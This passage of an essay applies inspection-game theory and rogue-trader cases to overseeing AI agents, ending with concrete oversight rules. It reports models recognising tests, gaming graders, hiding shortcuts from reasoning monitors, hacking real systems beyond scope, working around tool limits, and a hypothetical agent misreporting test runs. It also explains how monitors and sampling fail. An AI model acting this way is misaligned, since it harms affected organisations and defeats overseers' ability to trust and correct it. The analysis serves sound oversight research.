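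Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less attractive. In the same example, if inspections succeed half the time but also wrongly condemn one honest person in ten, the required rate rises from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent.

So far the inspector has followed a fixed rule. If she can change her mind, she has a reason to stop inspecting once everybody is honest, because inspections cost money, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. When both sides choose freely, the usual solution is that each acts at random and some cheating continues. An inspector can do better by announcing an inspection rate and committing to it. In *Inspection games*, a survey of this research, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership.

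Much of the theory concerns arms control, where the inspected party often knows the rules in detail. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that inspectors disclose their procedures in advance, and allow for false alarms. They find that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party will then comply. So the theory supports publishing the inspection rate and method while keeping individual choices secret.

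Visible inspections can still reveal how many are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, and a cheat who can count them. Suppose she has one inspection for ten days, it always succeeds, and the penalty is again nine times the gain. By the paper's formula, she should inspect on the first day with a probability of 1 in 19. As long as she hasn't used the inspection, the probability should rise to 1 in 18 on the second day, and so on up to 1 in 11 on the ninth and certainty on the tenth.

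The inspector saves her inspection for the last day more than half the time, because a cheater is safe once she has used it. Even with this schedule, someone who waits for the inspection and then cheats will succeed 9 times out of 19.

If the inspector instead decides at random each day whether to inspect, with a probability just over 10 per cent, she also inspects about once in ten days on average. But a visit on Monday no longer affects the chance of one on Tuesday, so waiting doesn't help and cheating is never worthwhile. A trader whose desk has just had its annual audit may reasonably expect little scrutiny until the next one, so a bank should avoid giving its auditors a small quota of visits that traders can see them use up.

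### Many false entries by one trader

Hiding a loss for months usually takes many false entries, so even a small random sample has many chances to catch one. Klein made 426 false entries at Macquarie. If staff had checked 5 per cent of entries at random, the chance of missing every false one would have been (1 − 0.05q)⁴²⁶, where q is the chance that checking a false entry exposes it.

| Chance that an inspection succeeds (q) | Chance that all 426 escape |
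|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 in 3 billion |
| 50% | About 1 in 48,000 |
| 10% | 12% |
| 2% | 65% |

Inspecting a 5 per cent sample is more than enough to catch the trader if the inspections work even half the time. If only one in 50 works, he will probably escape.

These figures assume that each inspection succeeds or fails independently of the others. That is often wrong, because a trader who can forge one reply can usually forge the next. If the check instead worked every time on one trader in 50 and never on the other 49, a trader would have a 98 per cent chance of escaping, however many false entries he made. Real checks probably fall between these extremes, so a bank gains more from using two quite different checks than from repeating one.

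Kerviel's case gives a rough idea of how low q can be. The bank's inspectors linked 39 alerts directly to his fraud. If each had independently had a probability q of exposing him, the chance that all 39 failed would be (1 − q)^39, which is 5 per cent when q is about 7 per cent. With a higher q, he would have needed very good luck to last as long as he did.

One of the 39 was probably the alert that finally exposed him, in which case only 38 failed and the limit rises slightly, from 7.4 to 7.6 per cent. The assumption that the alerts were independent matters more. Several concerned the same trades, and staff who had already believed Kerviel once may have been more willing to believe him again. If the 39 alerts were equivalent to only 20 independent chances, the limit would be about 14 per cent.

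The estimate may also be too low for traders in general, because Kerviel is famous partly for surviving so many alerts. But it covers only what happened after staff had noticed something. A routine look at one of his false trades was even less likely to expose him, because staff first had to notice that something was wrong.

If an inspection has a 7 per cent chance of detecting a false entry, a penalty of nine times the trader's gain would not deter him, even if every entry were inspected. The penalty would have to be more than 13 times his gain. A direct call to the supposed counterparty should have close to a 100 per cent chance of detecting a false entry, unless the trader controls who answers.

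Deterrence also works much less well on somebody who has already started. The formula compares cheating with an honest option that carries no penalty, which a trader with a hidden loss no longer has. He is certain to be punished if he confesses but might escape if he carries on, so carrying on looks better unless inspection is certain. His losses may grow, though the bank bears most of them. Inspections can therefore discourage the first false entry, but after that they mainly help the bank find later ones. Treating early confessions more leniently might encourage more of them, but it would also make the first false entry less risky.

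### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

These models assume that people respond to the odds of an inspection. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested this in 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present the results at a public meeting. Olken chose these villages at random by subdistrict, because officials in neighbouring villages talk to each other and might all have expected an audit if only some of their villages had been chosen.

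To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other members of the team surveyed local prices and asked workers about their pay. Olken then compared the estimated cost with the village's reported spending. Some material is lost in any construction, so he also built four short test roads to measure that loss.

In villages with the usual odds of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the spending on roads was missing. In the audited villages it was 19.2 per cent, a reduction of about 30 per cent. The difference was borderline statistically significant, and clearer when Olken included culverts and other small works. One version of the analysis found a smaller effect on roads alone, of 4.8 percentage points. There is fairly good evidence that audits reduced missing spending, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

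The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the audit itself. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that auditors had already visited during construction did about as well as those still waiting for a visit.

More surprisingly, a lot of money still went missing when an audit was certain. In terms of the inspection game, p was 100 per cent, so either the inspections often failed or the penalty was too small. Olken found evidence of both. The auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of the villages, but these were mostly breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or unwritten tenders. Villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, so the auditors could tell the worse villages from the better ones, but they rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution.

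Village heads who faced an election within two years responded most strongly to the prospect of an audit. Olken estimated that only about 6 per cent of spending was missing in their villages when an audit was certain. They had more to lose from a bad report read out in public, which fits the idea that inspections and penalties strengthen each other. This comparison is weaker than the main one because Olken could not randomly assign which heads faced an election.

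Officials also adapted to what auditors could see. Even in the ordinary villages, they had stolen almost entirely by exaggerating quantities rather than prices. The price of gravel is easier to find out than the amount under a road. In the audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages. The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Olken thinks some officials replaced theft with favours to their families, though he acknowledges they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

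He also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring themselves. In some villages his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials explained their spending, and in others it added anonymous comment forms. On average, neither made much difference to how much money went missing. The forms seemed to help when schools handed them out, but not when neighbourhood heads with ties to the village government did. Forms handed out by the heads also came back with more favourable comments, even though more money was missing in those villages. As with Iguchi and the custody statements, outside information was less useful when it passed through people with something to hide.

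Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and judged the villagers more favourably. They found that participation greatly reduced missing money in villages that were not certain to be audited, but had no effect in those that were. They argue that villagers make less effort when they expect auditors to do the job. This is plausible, and something similar happened at UBS, which dropped a review of its ETF business because auditors had recently covered the desk. But the finding comes from dividing the same villages into smaller groups, so it needs testing on new data.

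The audits seem to have been worth their cost. Each cost about $335, and Olken estimated a net benefit of around $250 per village after allowing for other costs, though that figure depends on rough assumptions about how long the roads will last. He suggested that a lower audit rate might achieve much of the same effect for less money, but the experiment tested only audit probabilities of 4 and 100 per cent. It also covered only one round of construction, and he warned that officials who met the same auditors every year might learn to bribe them.

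### Rechecking pollution auditors in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested random checks at an intermediate rate. Factories that could pollute heavily had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of a proper audit for most factories, which suggests that some auditors were skipping some measurements.

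Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, which they chose at random. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
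- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The third part closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. Auditors knew the rate and the method, but the engineers arrived unannounced.

The team also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had put 73 per cent of these factories at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, evidently knowing that such readings would avoid attention. The independent engineers found only 19 per cent in that range, and 59 per cent over the limit.

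Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement can't be explained only by more honest firms joining the trial.

Auditors still filed some false reports under the new rules. They reported particle levels just below the limit at 39 per cent of factories, while the engineers measured levels in that range at 14 per cent.

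Factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) A few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

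Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share that met the legal limit barely changed. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut the power supply less than 10 per cent of the time when a reading was slightly above the limit, but over 70 per cent of the time when it was more than ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to the penalty they expected, as the inspection game predicts, and many could break the law at little risk.

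Factories knew when the auditor was coming, so they could also run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. About three in ten submitted no report in a given year, under both the old and the new rules, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty factories under the old rules avoided scrutiny this way. Audit firms adapted too. After the engineers had rechecked one of a firm's clients, the firm seems to have become more accurate at factories under the old rules, where it had not expected rechecks.

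Because the trial tested the four changes together, it can't show how much the random rechecks achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not assign it at random. They also doubt that the changes would work well separately. An auditor who needs a factory's business next year has a reason to be lenient even if somebody may recheck the readings, and a higher fee without rechecks gives the auditor no added reason to be accurate.

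The old system was so weak that almost any independent check might have improved it. Each factory chose and paid the person who reported on it, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The trial is therefore better evidence that auditors respond to random rechecks they know about than evidence of how much a bank would gain by adding rechecks to controls that are already fairly independent.

The regulator later adopted much of the package for the whole state. Its leaders approved random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts in 2012, and the changes took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial. The accuracy bonus is not among the changes 3ie lists, so the statewide system may work less well than the trial did. The researchers also warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually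 collude with the auditors, which a two-year trial could easily miss.

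## What AI agents know about their oversight and how they have behaved

An AI model that recognises a test could behave well only while the test lasts, like the factories in Gujarat that could run their pollution controls just for the auditor's visit. The main public evidence on whether models do this comes from system cards (the safety documents that AI companies publish with new models), incident reports and outside reviews. Much of it concerns the Claude models made by Anthropic, which published several long accounts of its own incidents in 2026. The amount of detail therefore doesn't show whose models behave worst.

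### How an agent learns about its oversight

A language model's training text can include what companies publish about their controls. An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describes in detail how the company monitors its own internal use of Claude. A later model may train on that appendix or on discussion of it, much as a trader at UBS could have read Société Générale's report on Kerviel.

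An agent's instructions sometimes describe its situation incorrectly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it connected.

Agents also learn about their oversight from files and tools. An agent that writes software may be working on the code that monitors it, and when a tool blocks a request, the agent learns where a limit is.

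Feedback in training has no close equivalent in a bank. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. The model can pick up habits that suit its graders even if nobody tells it about the graders. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had carried the habit over from tasks that did. It also piled on caveats, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company threw away three days of training and changed the tasks.

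### Knowledge, use and intent

Here, an agent "knows" about a check only in the sense that its output or internal calculations reflect information about the check. It uses that knowledge if it would have behaved differently without it, which researchers can test by changing the information and keeping the rest of the situation the same. A much stronger claim is that the agent has a lasting aim to deceive, meaning that it would keep trying to mislead its overseers across different tasks, even when this didn't help with the task at hand. The distinction applies to people too, since Klein heard about the $50,000 threshold two weeks before he began using it, and plenty of honest traders must have known the number.

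In the September assessment, researchers asked Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, whether its actions might have caused harm. It was more willing to admit this when they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. But its answers were inconsistent and other factors also biased them, so this is only modest evidence that it adjusts what it says to its audience. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had tried to evade oversight, hide what it had done or pursue a goal beyond the exercise.

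Another experiment shows that an agent can work against a monitor even if it doesn't want to deceive for its own sake. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In later simulations, the model tampered with its own scoring and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. It appeared to want high scores, and the monitoring made it harder to get them by cheating. This may be almost as bad for the people who run the monitor as an aim to deceive, because the agent has a reason to defeat the monitor whenever honest work would score less. None of the company's public models behaved as badly in the same hacking simulations.

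Some tests check for intent more directly. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes scenarios in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. If a model does this in many different settings, a lasting aim becomes a more plausible explanation. But these scenarios are staged, and their value depends partly on whether the model can tell that they are.

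### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. Researchers call these mentions verbalised awareness.

Counting how often a model says it is being tested can miss many cases in which it recognises a test without saying so. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that tried to elicit blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested. Because the tests were variations on just three stories, Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them when it said nothing, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation of that kind.

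Researchers can also examine a model's internal representations, the patterns of numbers it computes as it works. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, from mid-2026, Anthropic reported that verbalised awareness of being tested was significantly higher than in earlier models, and that the model's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but thought the trend worth watching closely.

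For example, a model could misbehave in 2 per cent of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour that the tests find |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% |

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the results make it look ten times safer than it is, and running more tests makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error. Researchers could discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but that would work only if it hadn't noticed the test in the remaining runs. Anthropic's comment about Haiku 4.5 suggests that it might have noticed without saying so.

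A test could also exaggerate how badly a model would behave at work. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini takes fewer unethical actions when it reasons that somebody is testing its behaviour, but more when it reasons that it is in a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences.

This would be reassuring if models could reliably tell simulations from reality. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems, whereas rogue traders seem to have known that the market was real.

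Anthropic later recreated parts of the incident to test newer models. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations. The lower rate might reflect better behaviour, but it is hard to know what either rate would be on a system the model took to be real.

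The companies also acknowledge the problem in their formal risk assessments. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness together with deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A model that recognised a test of dangerous skills could do badly on purpose, which would lead the company to underestimate the model's abilities.

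### When training penalised the written reasoning

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model continuing to write down what matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally damaged this evidence. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

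Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a great improvement. UBS's managers had a similar problem when they measured how quickly staff cleared breaks. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The accident doesn't prove that the model decided to hide something. If a shortcut still earns a reward and mentioning it brings a penalty, training will favour taking the shortcut silently. A company could therefore teach an agent to conceal things without the agent having learned about its oversight in the ordinary sense or intending to mislead a monitor. The bank cases differ in an important way, because each trader knew that his entries were false.

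Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake as Google. It found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on written reasoning, and traced the problem to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, partly to fix this, and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for various faults. Anthropic does not say how much the accidental training changed its models' reasoning, so Google's figures can't be applied to Claude.

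Google also tested whether Gemini 4 Argon would sabotage safety monitoring. The model did not do so in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how such tests, called honeypots, can work. The researchers give a model a coding task in real internal software for alignment research, with a chance to tamper with a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning. They don't plant vulnerabilities, and an honest model would have no reason to tamper with the safeguard.

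The result is more convincing because the tasks were realistic, which gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested. It is decent evidence that Gemini 4 Argon has no strong, general tendency to sabotage its monitors, but much weaker evidence about a model that sabotages them only in rare circumstances or one that recognised the honeypots. The attempts to game grading also suggest that a model can behave well towards a monitor and still exploit a different kind of check.

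### What Claude did on real systems, and when people noticed

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases less serious than those in the September assessment. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around limits on one of its own tools. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

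One of the four hacking incidents in the September assessment happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. In July the company had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and found the other three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts, and staff noticed this only while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Société Générale was similarly lucky with its older copy of Kerviel's trades.

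The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which makes it fairly unlikely that many similar break-ins remain undiscovered in those records. But the scan would not necessarily find misconduct that didn't involve the internet, and a Claude model might tend to accept another Claude model's reasoning.

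Claude's behavior went unnoticed for months because Anthropic monitored only some high-risk evaluations in real time and generally ran automated reviews on just a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. Claude was not trying to hide, and these accounts contain no evidence that it had studied the review schedule the way Kerviel learned the timetable of his bank's checks.

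The cause of the misconduct is harder to establish. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly called the internet a simulation. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that critics objected to a letter to Congress, later walked back, that blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. By September, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

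Researchers restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence available to them. When the evidence made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when it was given clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

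The company describes the faults as biased reasoning and recklessness, which are serious in an agent with access to real systems but aren't the same as a plan to deceive. When the company examined the models' internal representations, it found weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or inconsistent with it. This doesn't establish whether the model misled its readers or, in some sense, itself. The lack of a stated plan to deceive is only partial evidence that there wasn't one, because a model doesn't always write down everything that affects its actions.

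Researchers then checked whether the company's monitors would have caught the three main incidents.

| Type of monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block an action | Caught the behaviour reliably |
| Hacking safeguards on the public model Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Safeguards for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
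| New monitors that review written reasoning afterwards | Missed Mythos 5 but caught the others |

The last monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Staff at several banks similarly closed their inquiries after hearing a plausible explanation from the trader. The company already knew about these incidents when it tested the monitors, so the good results in the other rows show that the monitors can recognise this kind of behaviour but are weaker evidence that they would recognise new kinds.

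Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's hacking safeguards were off. The rate is alarming for that setting, but it can't be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves for ordinary customers, who get a model with safeguards and rarely ask it to attack anything.

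### METR's review of the risk report

In its August report, Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that differ from what their developers intended. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all their behaviour without the company knowing. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument relied heavily on such misalignment being absent.

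In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

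This is a much weaker endorsement than the shared word "low" suggests. A bank whose traders have tiny limits may never suffer a large loss, but its managers learn very little from that about whether their controls would catch a fraud. If they raise the limits, they lose that reassurance. A similar change has already begun for AI models, at least in hacking. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released after the period that the risk report covers, Anthropic says these models have the strongest overall hacking abilities of any it had released.

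METR particularly doubted the monitoring. It had read the internal version of the risk report, and examples there that the company withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers can't judge those examples, but they should probably view the monitoring less favourably than they would from the public report alone.

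METR relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report for its review, which it described as relatively lightweight. A reviewer working from a company's own report can find flaws in the company's argument more easily than it can find incidents the company missed. Anthropic could also veto publication or remove any part of the text, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

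After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty since the recent disclosures. Its pre-release audits had not shown that Mythos 5 could behave this badly, partly because the company had never run a test in which a hacking exercise gave mixed signals about what was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

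Under a separate agreement about the four hacking incidents, Anthropic has since promised to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The first phase was to last eight weeks. With that access, METR can search for cases that Anthropic did not select, which it could not do from the risk report.

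## Which lessons from banks apply to AI agents

Some security researchers already treat AI agents as insiders, meaning anyone who has trusted access to an organisation and could misuse it. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the usual definition of an insider still works if "entity" replaces "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, goes further and calls the risk from AI models in sensitive government work "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. The technology writer Q McCallum compares agents with rogue traders, using Barings as his example.

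JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommends making AI agents' actions traceable, keeping their access narrow and sometimes requiring approval by two people. But it warns against framing agents as "synthetic employees". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) think organisations can extend separation of duties and audit trails to agents. But they also think that agents act too fast for checks designed around human speed, and that many copies of an agent can share the same flaw.

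The bank cases suggest six rules for overseeing an agent:

1. Collect evidence that the agent can neither supply nor change.
2. Copy records at times the agent does not choose.
3. Check at random, and not only above a fixed threshold.
4. Never close an alert on the agent's own explanation.
5. Count the alerts about each agent across all checks.
6. Judge monitors on what they find, and not on how fast they work.

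### Records outside the agent's reach

An agent usually writes a summary of its work, along with notes and comments. A company that relies on these is like a back office that sees only what the trader typed. It needs independent evidence, such as a log of the agent's commands kept under a separate account, or a database's own record of who changed it. The agent must not have permission to edit these records, because agents in Anthropic's staged scenarios have altered records and mislabelled transcripts.

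False records can also cause trouble without any sign of a plan to deceive. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which four agents worked together to organise an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. The agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. The file worked much like a fictitious trade, and a label showing who had created it, and from what source, would have helped.

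Storing logs takes less work than reading them. Barings received details of its margin calls every day, but nobody compared them with Leeson's reports. A full log may contain passwords and customers' data, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the systems it covers.

Copying records at unpredictable times can reveal a setting that an agent changes partway through a task and changes back before the end, which a review of the finished work would miss. Société Générale caught Kerviel partly because the finance department held a copy of his trades from before he cancelled them. A company could take similar copies of its settings, permissions and important files at random times. If it already logs every command, the copies add less, but they can still reveal changes made by a program that the agent started. Copying a large database several times a day would be expensive, so most companies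 would have to copy only the most important records.

### Random checks below the limit

McCallum suggests that a company might require human approval if an agent places more than ten orders an hour. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a fault, but if it were the only trigger for a review, an agent could place 240 orders a day without anyone looking at one. The agent may also know the limit from its instructions or because a tool rejected its eleventh order, whereas Klein had to ask a colleague about Macquarie's $50,000 threshold.

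The company can keep the limit and also have reviewers check a random sample of the orders below it. A program that the agent can't access should draw the sample after the work is finished. The agent may know the sampling rate, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did, as long as it can't predict which orders will be chosen. The main drawbacks are the reviewers' wages and boredom, because they will spend nearly all their time checking honest work. JPMorgan Chase thinks occasional spot checks may be enough for low-risk systems, which seems right if the agent can't do much harm.

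### Alerts that stay open

Kerviel, Adoboli and Klein all ended inquiries by giving an explanation or by removing the entry that had caused concern. An agent can do both within seconds, and its explanations may be more fluent than a trader's. Investigators should therefore settle each alert with evidence that did not come from the agent, though the agent's answer may still help them decide where to look. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings about training environments after its reviewers wrongly dismissed some.

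Most alerts will be false, and investigating every one in depth would be slow. The company needs a quick, independent check for each common type of alert, like telephoning the other bank. For example, if an agent reports that its code passed the tests, a person or a separate program can rerun them.

Counting alerts is harder for agents than for traders, because it isn't obvious what counts as one agent. A company may run hundreds of copies of a model, each for a few minutes. Reid and colleagues recommend a separate identity for each running copy, because agents that share an account are impossible to tell apart in a log. Ordinary access reviews don't solve this problem because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, they depend on managers and employees vouching for people's access, and so leave agents' access unreviewed.

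The company should count alerts by model version and type of task as well as by copy. If 50 copies of a model each cause one alert, no single copy looks suspicious, but all 50 share whatever flaw the model has. The company should also divide each count by the amount of work done, because a busy agent will cause more false alarms. Counting this way requires one place where every team sends its alerts, which Société Générale lacked.

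### Testing the monitors

UBS measured how quickly its staff cleared breaks, and a company could easily make the same mistake by judging the people or programs that review an agent on their speed. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the work that reviewers must approve and measuring how many they catch. JPMorgan Chase recommends studying patterns of approval and override, which can reveal reviewers who approve everything.

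Somebody has to invent realistic errors, keep them out of live systems and replace them once reviewers recognise them. The company also has to count false alarms, or a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, says firms often mistake controls for unnecessary friction. But some controls do cause friction, and if a company ignores it, staff may work around them.

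### A coding agent with access to billing software

Suppose a company uses copies of one AI model to maintain its billing software. The copies complete 400 tasks a day, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature. They can read and edit the code, run tests and propose changes, but they need permission to reach the internet or the live customer database.

The company keeps three records of each task: the agent's report, a separate system's log of every command, and the histories kept by the code store and database. A program checks the report against the log and histories to find work that the agent reported but did not do, and actions that it took but did not report.

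| What gets reviewed | By whom | When | Cases a day | Staff hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | An automated monitor built on another developer's model | During the task | 400 | 0 |
| Actions that are hard to undo | An engineer outside the billing team | Before the action | 8 | 2 |
| Tasks that the monitor flags | Security staff | The same day | About 8 | 4 |
| A random 5 per cent of tasks | Security staff | After the task | 20 | 10 |

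The total is 16 hours, or two full-time reviewers, which is about two and a half minutes of human attention per task. The security staff should not report to the head of the billing team, who wants the features finished. At Allfirst, the treasurer was responsible for both Rusnak's profits and the people who checked him.

Suppose that one task in 1,000 involves serious misconduct, and that the monitor flags 80 per cent of those tasks and 2 per cent of the rest. The company will get about eight false alarms a day and one real alert roughly every three days, so about 1 alert in 26 is real. Staff who have dismissed 25 false alarms in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next alert too.

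The random sample will rarely catch a bad task by itself. If reviewers recognise half of the bad tasks they read, they should find one about every 100 working days. The sample's main use is to show what the monitor misses, though it can't rule out misconduct. In a month of 20 working days, reviewers will read 400 tasks. If they find nothing wrong, and would have recognised any misconduct they saw, the company can be about 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 task in 130 is bad, which still allows for up to three bad tasks a day. The company could learn more from the same hours by sampling more of the tasks that touch payments or permissions, as long as the choice within each group stays random.

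One morning the monitor flags a change to the way the software calculates refunds. The agent reports that all 1,200 tests passed, but the log shows that only 900 ran. Security staff suspend that copy's access and save its files so that nothing changes while they investigate. An engineer then runs all 1,200 tests on a separate machine, and 40 of the missing 300 fail.

They ask the agent only after that, and it replies that it skipped the slow tests to save time. This may be true, but it doesn't explain why the report was wrong. If the agent offers to run the missing tests and correct its report, they keep the alert open, because the correction would remove this discrepancy without showing how often similar ones have happened before.

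The staff search the log for other tasks in which the agent reported more tests than it ran. If they find none, the error is probably isolated. If they find 60, spread over many copies, the fault is probably in the model or its instructions. The company should then stop all copies from changing the software, recheck the 60 tasks and tell the model's developer. A second member of the security team closes the alert after reading the results of the tests and the search. The alert stays in the count whatever the search finds.

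Anthropic already uses some of these layers on its own coding agents. An earlier Anthropic risk report lists monitoring of the agents' work after the fact, monitoring of proposed code changes and separate security monitoring.

### What could deter an agent

The traders had salaries, bonuses and reputations to protect, and knew they could go to prison. Reid and colleagues write that dismissal and legal liability do not deter agents. The inspection formula needs a penalty, but it is hard to say what that would be for an agent already at work. A company could threaten to shut the agent down or retrain it, but the threat would work only if the agent acted to avoid those outcomes. Such an agent would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, so the company might be worse off.

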